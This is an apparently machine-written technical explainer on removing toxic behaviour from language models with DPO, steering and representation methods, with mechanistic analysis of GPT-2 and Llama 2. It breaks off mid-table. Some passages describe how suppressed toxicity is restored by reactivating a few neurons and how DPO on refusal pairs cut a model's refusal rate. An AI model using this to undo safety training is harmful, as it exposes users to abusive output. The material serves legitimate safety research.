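# Unlearning Toxic Behaviour in Language Models: Representation-Based Methods and Preference Optimisation

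## What toxic text is, how it is scored, and where a model can be changed

Language models learn by predicting the next word in large collections of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is abusive, and a model trained on it can produce insults, slurs and threats, which researchers call toxic output. Several kinds of further training are designed to prevent this. The best known, preference optimisation, makes inoffensive text more probable and abuse less probable. Representation-based methods change the model's internal numbers, from which it computes those probabilities.

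Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free text classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Its definition covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that would probably make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, distinguishes toxicity from hate speech, which targets people because of a protected characteristic. A *toxicity score* is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to perceive a text as toxic.

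### Why a model continues a prompt with abuse

A pretrained model estimates which words are likely to follow the text so far, so it will sometimes write abuse where abuse is a likely continuation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used Perspective to measure how much toxic text the training data contains. Of the roughly 8 million web documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many detoxification experiments still use, 4.3% scored 0.5 or higher. OpenAI had already filtered that collection using a blocklist of offensive Reddit forums.

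The share is small, but it affects the output. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations from GPT-2 for each prompt (the opening text the model continues). At least one continuation was toxic for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic prompts. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs only lowered those figures to 81% and 43%, so GPT-2 often produced toxic text without using the listed words.

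The prompt also affects how toxic a model's output is. In tests of *GLaM* (2021), a large Google language model, the toxicity of the continuation closely followed that of the prompt. By contrast, in human-written web sentences that Gehman and colleagues split in half, the toxicity of the two halves was very slightly anti-correlated (r = −0.08), though this is probably due in part to how they sampled the sentences.

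Gehman and colleagues also tried training the model further on non-toxic web text, which cut the figure for toxic prompts from 88% to 59%, and for non-toxic prompts from 48% to 23%. They asked whether a model could ever fully "forget" toxicity it had already learned. The goal of *unlearning* is to remove a chosen behaviour or piece of knowledge from a trained model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) traces the term to the older problem of undoing the influence of particular training examples without retraining from scratch. Researchers usually can't guarantee that this influence is gone from a large language model, so they judge unlearning by how the model performs on tests.

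When a model stops writing insults, such tests do not show whether the mechanism that produced them is gone (*removal*) or is still there but kept inactive (*suppression*). *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found suppression in GPT-2, where preference training left the weights that promote toxic words almost unchanged. The distinction matters most for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can train it further, and a little fine-tuning may bring back an unlearned behaviour (*relearning*). *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sets removal as the standard, meaning that even an attacker with full access to the model should be unable to recover the capability.

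### Inside the network

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, each vector has 1,024 entries. Each of the model's 24 layers reads the vector and adds its output to it. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and a token's vector at a given layer is called an *activation*, or hidden representation.

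A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately, and Lee and colleagues, following earlier work by Geva and others, write its output as a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the MLP. Every neuron i has two fixed vectors, a *key vector* kᵢ and a *value vector* vᵢ. The key vector determines when the neuron fires. Its dot product with x, passed through a non-linear function σ, gives the strength mᵢ. The neuron then adds vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the residual stream. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, about 98,000 in all. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models use a gated MLP, in which mᵢ is multiplied by a further dot product, but the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, as Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024)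 show in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*

After the last layer, the output layer holds a vector e for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product e · x is that token's raw score, and its probability is proportional to exp(e · x). Adding mᵢvᵢ to x multiplies exp(e · x) by exp(mᵢ e · vᵢ). So if a neuron fires positively and its value vector points the same way as the vector for a swear word, it raises that word's raw score. Lee and colleagues found value vectors in GPT-2 medium whose most strongly promoted tokens are obscenities or insults. The one most closely aligned with toxicity belongs to neuron 770 in layer 19.

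They located these neurons with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property of the text. They trained it on 561,808 online comments from a public Jigsaw dataset, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. They averaged each comment's last-layer activations over all its tokens, then fitted a single vector W whose dot product with that average separates the two classes. The probe reached 94% accuracy on comments held back from training. W is one example of a *toxicity direction*, a direction in activation space along which toxic and non-toxic text differ. Value vectors with a high cosine similarity to W (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) are the candidates for toxic neurons.

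High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that it affects what the model writes. Yang and colleagues tested whether it does by subtracting a multiple of W from the last-layer activation during generation. The toxicity score of GPT-2 medium fell from 0.545 to 0.310, and the scores of three larger models also fell.

A toxicity direction can also come from matched sentences. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, subtract the activations for non-toxic sentences from those for their toxic counterparts, then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of difference. In GPT-2, the top two directions corresponded to swear words and insults. The next two corresponded to subject matter such as politics, so some of the differences between the sentences are unrelated to toxicity. Atil and colleagues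 trained separate probes at several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so a direction that fits the last layer may fit an early one badly.

### Where an intervention can act

An intervention can act on the output probabilities, on the activations, or directly on the weights, the learned parameters that include the key and value vectors. All fine-tuning changes weights, so it is more useful to distinguish methods by where the training signal enters. An *output-level method* computes its loss (the quantity that training reduces) from the probabilities the model gives to text. A *representation-level method* acts on activations, or on weights chosen by what they add to activations.

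Methods also differ in the examples they need. A *forget set* holds examples of behaviour the model should lose, and a *retain set* holds examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. A *preference pair* is one prompt with a preferred, non-toxic continuation and a dispreferred, toxic one. Many methods also keep a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before the intervention, so that training can penalise drift from it.

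| Where it acts | Method | What the loss or edit works on |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | DPO (direct preference optimisation) | Probability of the non-toxic continuation relative to the toxic one |
| Output probabilities | NPO (negative preference optimisation) | Probability of the toxic continuation |
| Activations, in training | RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) | Activations on toxic text, pushed towards a random vector |
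| Activations, in training | Circuit breakers | Activations on toxic text, pushed away from their original direction |
| Activations, in training | Layer-specific probe training | The part of the activation that lies along the toxicity direction, at several layers |
| Activations, in training | REPO (representation erasure-based preference optimisation) | Differences between activations on toxic and non-toxic continuations |
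| Activations, during generation | Steering | The last-layer activation, minus a toxicity vector; no weights change |
| Weights | ProFS (projection filter for subspaces) and GLOSS | MLP weights, from which a one-off edit removes toxic directions |

These categories overlap somewhat. REPO, for instance, erases differences between activations, but it protects ordinary behaviour with a second term that compares the model's output probabilities with those of the reference model.

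### The prompts and the pairs

Many of the experiments take their test prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues built this dataset by taking sentences from an open replica of GPT-2's training data and scoring them with Perspective. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and split each sentence in two. The first halves became the 100,000 prompts, which average about 12 tokens.

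Studies of detoxification often use only the hardest part of this set. Gehman and colleagues counted 1,225 prompts that had drawn at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 from every unmodified model they tried; the "challenge" subset in later studies has 1,199. Some of these prompts are already toxic. Others are harmless but break off just where an obscenity would fit, such as "So I'm starting to think she's full of". Because the prompts were chosen for drawing toxic text from models, a score on this subset measures something close to a worst case and is a poor guide to how often a model would be abusive in ordinary use.

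Several studies train on 24,576 preference pairs that Lee and colleagues made. The prompts are sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 wrote the non-toxic continuations by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations with PPLM (plug and play language models), which attaches a classifier to the model, in this case the toxicity probe W. As the model writes, PPLM calculates which change in the activations would make the classifier more confident, and shifts the activations that way.

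Both continuations in a synthetic pair follow the same prompt, so they tend to share a topic. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues argue that a method trained on these pairs is therefore less likely to mistake a change of subject for toxicity. But the toxic half contains only the kind of toxicity that one probe on one model could induce from encyclopaedic prompts. RealToxicityPrompts is thus the more demanding test, because its prompts come from a different source. Atil and colleagues instead took their forget set from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites, and their retain set from WikiText.

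### The scorers and the measures of ability

Lee and colleagues and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues both use Perspective to score continuations. Gehman and colleagues treated the score as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised it against a sample that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text. A score of 0.8 does not mean twice the severity of 0.4, nor does an average of 0.45 mean that 45% of continuations were toxic. As a rough check, Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them.

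Yang and colleagues instead used Detoxify, an open classifier built on the BERT language model. Anyone can download it and keep a fixed copy, which is an advantage over a remote service. But it is not an independent measure, because its training data come from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. According to its documentation, it also scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's intent. Atil and colleagues scored the challenge prompts with another classifier, trained on the TRuST dataset.

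A model that produced only gibberish would score well on toxicity, so the studies also measure what else has changed. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, here Wikitext-2. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual token, and lower is better. Token-overlap F1 compares the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence with the real one. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of generated tokens that appear in the real continuation, and recall, the share of real tokens that appear in the generated one. Even the unmodified GPT-2 medium scores only 0.193, because a sentence has many reasonable continuations.

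Some studies also test whether a model can still answer questions, which neither measure covers. They use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Small models barely beat guessing, so Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues ran it only on Gemma 2B, which scored 41.8% before detoxification.

### One model, three scores

Toxicity scores differ between papers even when the prompts and starting model are the same. On the 1,199 challenge prompts, Lee and colleagues measured a score of 0.453 for GPT-2 medium before any intervention, Yang and colleagues measured 0.545, and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured 0.513.

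The toxicity scores of 0.453 and 0.545 differ because one team used Perspective and the other used Detoxify, and possibly also because the teams generated text differently. The model doesn't explain the gap, since both teams report an F1 of 0.193 and their perplexities nearly match, at 21.7 for Lee and colleagues and 21.8 for Yang and colleagues (converted from a log-perplexity of 3.08).

The gap between 0.453 and 0.513 is harder to explain, as both figures come from Perspective. One possible cause is that Jigsaw has retrained Perspective without version numbers and often without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that when RealToxicityPrompts was rescored in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical. Rescoring stored outputs from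 HELM, a public benchmark of 37 models, moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. But those changes lowered scores, and the later of the two GPT-2 studies has the higher figure. Decoding settings, the length of the continuations or a more recent retraining could each explain the gap.

Whatever the cause, a 0.06 difference between two measurements of the same untouched model is larger than the differences between the best methods within a single study. Rescoring everything at once would resolve this, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of scores for 5.9 million text snippets, which preserves a baseline but cannot be used to score new text.

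A toxicity score is therefore best compared with the unmodified model's score in the same study. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of this kind. They test DPO, NPO, RMU, circuit breakers and REPO on the same models with the same scorer, although REPO is their own method.

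## DPO: training GPT-2 to prefer the non-toxic continuation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of continuations, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, which requires sampling text from the language model throughout training. DPO optimises the same objective with a single loss on a fixed set of pairs of answers. When Rafailov and colleagues tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts, human judges preferred the DPO summary to the one from PPO, a common RLHF algorithm,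 58% of the time.

### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from a reward r(x, y), a number for how good continuation y is as a response to prompt x. Call the preferred continuation y⁺ and the dispreferred one y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts their rewards into the probability that a judge picks y⁺:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

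From here on, σ is this logistic sigmoid, not the non-linear function inside an MLP. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

Let π be the model in training and π₀ the reference model. For each prompt, RLHF looks for the π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

over the continuations that π itself writes. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, a measure of how far the model has drifted. The positive constant β sets how heavily drift counts against reward.

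This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a little algebra, the quantity to maximise becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π\* itself. In other words, the ideal model is the reference model with high-reward continuations scaled up and low-reward ones scaled down.

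The difficulty is Z(x), which is a sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so there are roughly 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward is now a log-ratio to the reference model plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both continuations in a pair follow the same prompt, so this term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The last step is to put the model in training in place of π\* and look for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. For one pair, the loss is

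L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The margin Δ compares how the two log probabilities have changed since training began. It starts at zero, because π starts as a copy of π₀.

### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L = −β σ(−βΔ) [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

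Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the probability of the preferred continuation up and the second pushes that of the dispreferred one down. Both terms have the same weight, σ(−βΔ), which is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model, using the rewards implied by π, gives to the wrong ranking.

With β = 0.5, a pair's weight starts at σ(0) = 0.5, because the margin is 0. Once the margin reaches 10, the weight is σ(−5), or about 0.007, which is 75 times smaller. Training on that pair has nearly stopped, and pairs with lower margins dominate the updates. If the model ranks a pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −10, the weight is close to 1.

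| Margin Δ | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.269 |
| 50 | below 0.001 | 0.007 |

A margin of 10 sounds large, but over continuations of 20 tokens it is only half a log unit per token.

The table also shows that with a smaller β, the weight stays high for longer and the model can move further from the reference before training slows. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

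The weight matters a good deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises log π(y⁺ | x) and lowers log π(y⁻ | x) without the weight. Nothing in that objective limits how far it can lower the probability of the dispreferred text, and on the Reddit posts the resulting model produced summaries that were mostly the word "when" repeated.

DPO only softly limits the margin between the non-toxic and toxic continuations. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the weight on each pair's gradient never quite reaches zero. Because the non-toxic continuation is preferred in every pair of a detoxification dataset, no finite margin is optimal, and the result depends partly on when training stops.

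### When the preferred text becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two continuations' changes in log-probability. If the preferred continuation gains 5 log units and the toxic one loses 5, the margin is 10. The margin and the loss are the same if the preferred continuation loses 5 and the toxic one loses 15, but the model has then become about 150 times less likely to write the preferred text.

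Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect *likelihood displacement*, in which the average log probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports a large displacement after running DPO on Pythia-410M, a model close in size to GPT-2 medium, with a public dataset of chatbot preferences. The margin grew by 14.45 log units only because the dispreferred responses fell further (26.35) than the preferred ones (11.90). Unrelated responses fell by 27.55. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement on test data as well, so it isn't confined to the training pairs.

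If both continuations lose probability, other continuations must gain it. To find out which ones, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

They explain this using the token vectors in the output layer. Let e₊ and e₋ be the vectors for the preferred and dispreferred tokens. Training moves the final activation along e₊ − e₋, and the other tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point the same way. When the two answers are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder may have little to do with the preferred answer.

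A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose token vectors had only one dimension, agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Then e₊ − e₋ = −1 − (−2) = +1. Moving the activation one unit in that direction adds 1 to the raw score of "Yes", takes 1 from "No" and takes 2 from "Never". The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, so the loss falls, but "Yes" is the winner. (Real training also changes the token vectors themselves, which helps "No" somewhat.)

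This can defeat the purpose of safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own answers. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, the model was trained to prefer one refusal over another.

For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

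CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's final activations over the tokens of each response. Groups of pairs with higher scores showed more displacement on a standard preference dataset, and the preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict displacement. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

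Another explanation is the downward push on the dispreferred response. If a training step lowers the log probability of one token by adjusting the raw scores directly, it raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. A token with probability 0.6 gets 60 times the increase of a token with probability 0.01. Over many steps, the most probable token gains probability at the expense of nearly all the others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* and finds that it grows stronger late in training, when the dispreferred response is already very unlikely. The Pythia results fit this explanation, since the model's most probable outputs gained 5.85 log units while the other responses became less probable.

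Displacement is common but not inevitable. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises a later argument by Rafailov and others that it must happen. If the preferred responses are random samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. This explains why displacement is common, but preferred responses are selected rather than sampled at random, and Razin and colleagues' low-scoring pairs are a direct counterexample.

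Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, identify a weakness in the derivation of DPO. They prove that the same loss also follows from a different problem that penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every optimal solution to that problem reduces the probability of each response in a pair to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original value.

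There are several ways to reduce displacement. Mouiche and Bahi weaken the training signal against a dispreferred response once it is improbable. In the Pythia experiment, preferred responses then gained 1.17 to 1.30 instead of losing 11.90, but the margin was smaller (8.48 to 8.90). Another method adds an ordinary supervised term that rewards the model for predicting the preferred text. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that displacement was largely absent with such a term, but it did not test the same setup without one. For refusals, Razin and colleagues found that the supervised term helped, but less than filtering the preference pairs.

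### Detoxifying GPT-2 medium

Lee and colleagues applied plain DPO, without any of these fixes, to the 24,576 synthetic pairs described earlier. The original GPT-2 medium was both the starting point and the reference model. They set β to 0.1, used batches of four pairs, and stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. They reported that this took about 6,000 pairs in the first version of the paper and 6,700 in the published one, roughly a quarter of the dataset.

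On the 1,199 challenge prompts, the average toxicity score fell 54%, from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikitext-2 rose from 21.7 to 23.34, so the average log probability of each correct token fell by about 0.07. F1 barely changed, going from 0.193 to 0.195.

They repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, a model about 20 times larger. Toxicity fell from 0.359 to 0.138, and perplexity rose by 8%, much as in GPT-2. Unlike in GPT-2, F1 dropped, from 0.227 to 0.194, so the larger model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences had less in common with the originals.

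DPO seems to typically cut the toxicity rate by about half. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), DPO with a text classifier as the judge lowered it from 0.23 to 0.11.

None of Lee and colleagues' three measures would detect likelihood displacement, but there are reasons to expect less of it here than in the Pythia experiment. Each pair contrasts toxic text with non-toxic text, whereas the refusal pairs that caused displacement mostly had two answers of the same kind. The training run was also short, while Mouiche and Bahi went through their 5,000 pairs at least five times, although at half the learning rate.

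It probably also helps that Lee and colleagues had GPT-2 write the preferred continuations by greedy decoding. The continuations therefore consist of the high-probability tokens that the squeezing effect favours, so in this dataset squeezing should mostly move probability towards the preferred text.

Other detoxification datasets may behave differently. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) trains the model to prefer a rewritten version of each toxic sentence, which can share much of the original's wording. Edit distance was a poor guide to displacement, so checking whether the shared wording causes displacement would require a CHES score or, more simply, a record of the preferred text's likelihood during training.

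Squeezing probability towards the most probable tokens also reduces variety. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists results for DPO on GPT-2 Large. The average toxicity score of the most toxic continuation per prompt fell from 0.385 to 0.180, while a diversity measure based on the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.87 to 0.76. Perplexity improved from 25.57 to 21.59, so a reader who looked only at toxicity and perplexity would miss the loss of variety.

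### Subtracting a vector instead

Lee and colleagues compared DPO with steering, which subtracts a multiple of a toxicity vector from the last-layer activation during generation without changing the weights.

They tried three vectors on each model: the probe vector W, the value vector of a single toxic neuron (neuron 770 in GPT-2), and the main direction shared by the 128 value vectors most similar to W, which they found using singular value decomposition. They chose the multiple so that perplexity was close to the DPO model's, which makes the toxicity scores roughly comparable.

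| Intervention | GPT-2 toxicity | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 F1 | Llama 2 toxicity | Llama 2 perplexity | Llama 2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 | 0.359 | 6.095 | 0.227 |
| Subtract the probe vector W | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 | 0.256 | 6.523 | 0.225 |
| Subtract one neuron's value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 | 0.171 | 6.518 | 0.225 |
| Subtract the shared direction | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 6.504 | 0.225 |
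| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 | 0.138 | 6.587 | 0.194 |

In both models, DPO reduces toxicity the most, but the best of the three vectors achieves 85% of DPO's reduction. On Llama 2, the best vector does this with almost no loss of F1, so the choice between it and DPO is fairly close on these measures.

Subtracting W worked best on GPT-2 and subtracting the single neuron's vector worked best on Llama 2, but each was the worst choice on the other model. Someone using this method on a new model would therefore have to test several vectors. The 85% figure also slightly overstates how well the method works, because the best vector was chosen using the test prompts.

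The two methods are also not fully independent, because the probe W guided the generation of the toxic continuations in the DPO dataset. Part of what DPO adds may be to build the probe's information into the weights. This is useful in practice because anyone who runs an open model can skip a subtraction step, whereas undoing DPO requires changing the weights or activations.

The change in a continuation can be small. Given the prompt "Holy", the original GPT-2 medium continues with an obscenity and then praise for a book. After DPO, it continues "cow, this is a great book! I've been reading". Subtracting neuron 770's vector gives "Cow! I've been waiting for this for a while." The DPO model completes "You are such a piece of" with "work" and goes on to compliment the person.

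In both examples the harmless word was already among GPT-2's five most probable next tokens, and DPO moved it to the top. Afterwards, the original obscenity still ranked fourth for "Holy" and third for "You are such a piece of". Greedy decoding would avoid it, but sampling could still produce it.

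## How DPO lowers toxicity inside the network

DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to text, so it doesn't specify what should change inside the model. Training could lower the loss by erasing the value vectors that promote insults, or by leaving them in place and stopping their neurons from firing. Lee and colleagues compared models before and after DPO and found that the vectors were still there. Yang and colleagues later found that reduced firing of the toxic neurons accounts for at most a quarter of the drop in toxicity, and that most of the drop comes from very small changes in a large number of other neurons.

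### An offset that keeps toxic neurons from firing

DPO hardly changed the weights of GPT-2 medium. Lee and colleagues compared the token embeddings, attention weights and MLP weights with the originals, and all of them, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99.

DPO did change the model's computation. The *logit lens* shows this on 295 prompts for which the original model's next token was one particular swear word. It applies the output layer to the activation at each intermediate layer as if that layer were the last, so the word's probability can be followed through the network. In the original model, the layers that promote the swear word most are all MLP layers. After DPO, those layers promote it far less.

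They promote it less because their toxic neurons fire less. Over 20 generated tokens for each of the 1,199 challenge prompts, the average activation of the most toxic neurons fell. A GPT-2 neuron fires positively whenever k · x is above zero, where k is its key vector and x is the residual stream. Geometrically, the key vector defines a plane through the activation space, and the neuron fires on one side of it. Let δ be the difference that DPO makes to the residual stream just before the neuron's layer. The neuron then receives

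k · (x + δ) = k · x + k · δ

If k · δ is negative enough, the total falls below zero and the neuron stays inactive, even though k and v are unchanged.

At layer 19, which contains neuron 770, the residual streams for different prompts all shifted in roughly the same direction, and the neuron's activation dropped. Lee and colleagues call this shift an *offset*. In their account, DPO bypasses toxicity by steering the residual stream around the regions where toxic neurons fire, leaving the neurons intact.

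### Why the value vectors move the opposite way

The offset δ has to come from earlier layers, so Lee and colleagues compared it with how each earlier value vector had moved during training. Most had moved in the opposite direction, especially in the layers closest to layer 19.

The explanation is GPT-2's non-linear function, the GELU. It is defined as GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For large positive z it is close to z. For negative z it is slightly negative instead of zero:

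| z | −3 | −0.75 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU(z) | −0.004 | −0.170 | 0 | 1.954 |

An "inactive" neuron therefore still adds a little of its value vector to the residual stream, with the sign reversed. If training changes the value vector v by Δv and the activation m stays the same, the neuron's output changes by mΔv. For example, if m is −0.1 and v moves by 0.001 against the direction of the offset, the output moves by 0.0001 along the offset. This change is tiny, but 10,000 such changes would add up to a full unit. GPT-2 medium has about 78,000 neurons before the MLP of layer 19, and most of them have negative activations on these prompts.

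The reversed movement that surprised Lee and colleagues follows from how gradient descent works. The gradient for a value vector is the gradient for the layer's output multiplied by m. When m is negative, the update moves the vector in the opposite direction to the change that would improve the output.

They suspect that the changes are small and widespread because DPO's objective penalises drift from the reference model. The training settings may be a simpler explanation. They trained for about 1,700 updates at a learning rate of one millionth, and RMSprop, the optimiser they used, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so no weight could have moved far. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and still found a cosine similarity of 0.99 for the value vectors, but they also added a separate KL penalty, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

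### Reactivating the neurons

If the toxic neurons are still intact after DPO, the toxic behaviour should be recoverable without toxic training data. Lee and colleagues found that making seven of these neurons easier to trigger raised the DPO model's toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, about the same as the original GPT-2's 0.453. Perplexity and F1 barely changed.

This is good evidence that DPO did not remove the ability to write toxic text, but weaker evidence that DPO works by making those neurons less active, because strengthening seven neurons that promote swear words might make any model more toxic, including the original GPT-2. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

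The published version of the paper adds Llama 2 7B, where the mechanism looks somewhat different. In Llama's gated MLPs, a neuron's activation is the product of a non-linear gate and a dot product, and both were lower after DPO for the most toxic neurons. The value vectors were again nearly unchanged, but Lee and colleagues did not find the pattern of shifts in earlier value vectors that they had seen in GPT-2. They describe the toxic neurons as "turned off" by the gating. The weights that compute the gate also barely changed, so its input presumably did, but they don't trace the source of that change.

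Reactivating toxic neurons in Llama 2 also worked less well. The score rose from 0.138 to 0.244 at best, about halfway back to the original 0.359. Either the wrong neurons were reactivated, or DPO had also lowered toxicity in some other way.

### How much of the drop comes from toxic neurons

Yang and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, who led the earlier paper, measured this directly. They trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO on the same 24,576 synthetic pairs, then used *activation patching*, which copies chosen activations from one model into another to see how much of a difference in behaviour they cause.

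They ran the original model with the toxic neurons' activations fixed at their average values in the DPO model, and let everything else run as usual. If DPO worked only by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, the patched model should be about as non-toxic as the DPO model.

They counted as toxic the 256 neurons whose value vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the probe vector W. Patching these neurons achieved 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A stricter definition counted a neuron as toxic only if GPT-4o judged at least one of the ten tokens closest to its value vector to be toxic. Only 59 neurons in GPT-2 and 3 to 14 in each of the other models qualified, and they accounted for 20% of the reduction in GPT-2 and under 2% in the others.

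So the bypass account is incomplete even for the model it was based on, and it explains very little about Llama and Gemma. The offset itself may help explain why.

The shift in the residual stream continues past the toxic neurons to the last layer, where it can directly lower the raw scores of toxic tokens. Patching the toxic neurons does not capture this direct effect. The steering results also suggest such an effect, since subtracting W at the last layer lowers toxicity after every neuron has already fired.

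### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron writes along the toxicity direction after DPO:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · W/‖W‖

A positive Δᵢ means that, after DPO, the neuron pushes the residual stream less towards toxicity or more away from it. Between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive Δᵢ, depending on the model. All the others shifted towards toxicity. These opposing changes mostly cancel, and the drop in toxicity is their net effect.

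Neurons with a positive Δᵢ fall into four groups. A neuron is toxic-aligned if its value vector has a positive dot product with W, and anti-toxic if the dot product is negative. Each of these two types is split by whether the neuron's average activation was positive or negative before DPO.

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | What the neuron wrote before DPO | Change in activation | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
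|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned | Positive | Toxicity | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic-aligned | Negative | The opposite of toxicity | Falls | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | The opposite of toxicity | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
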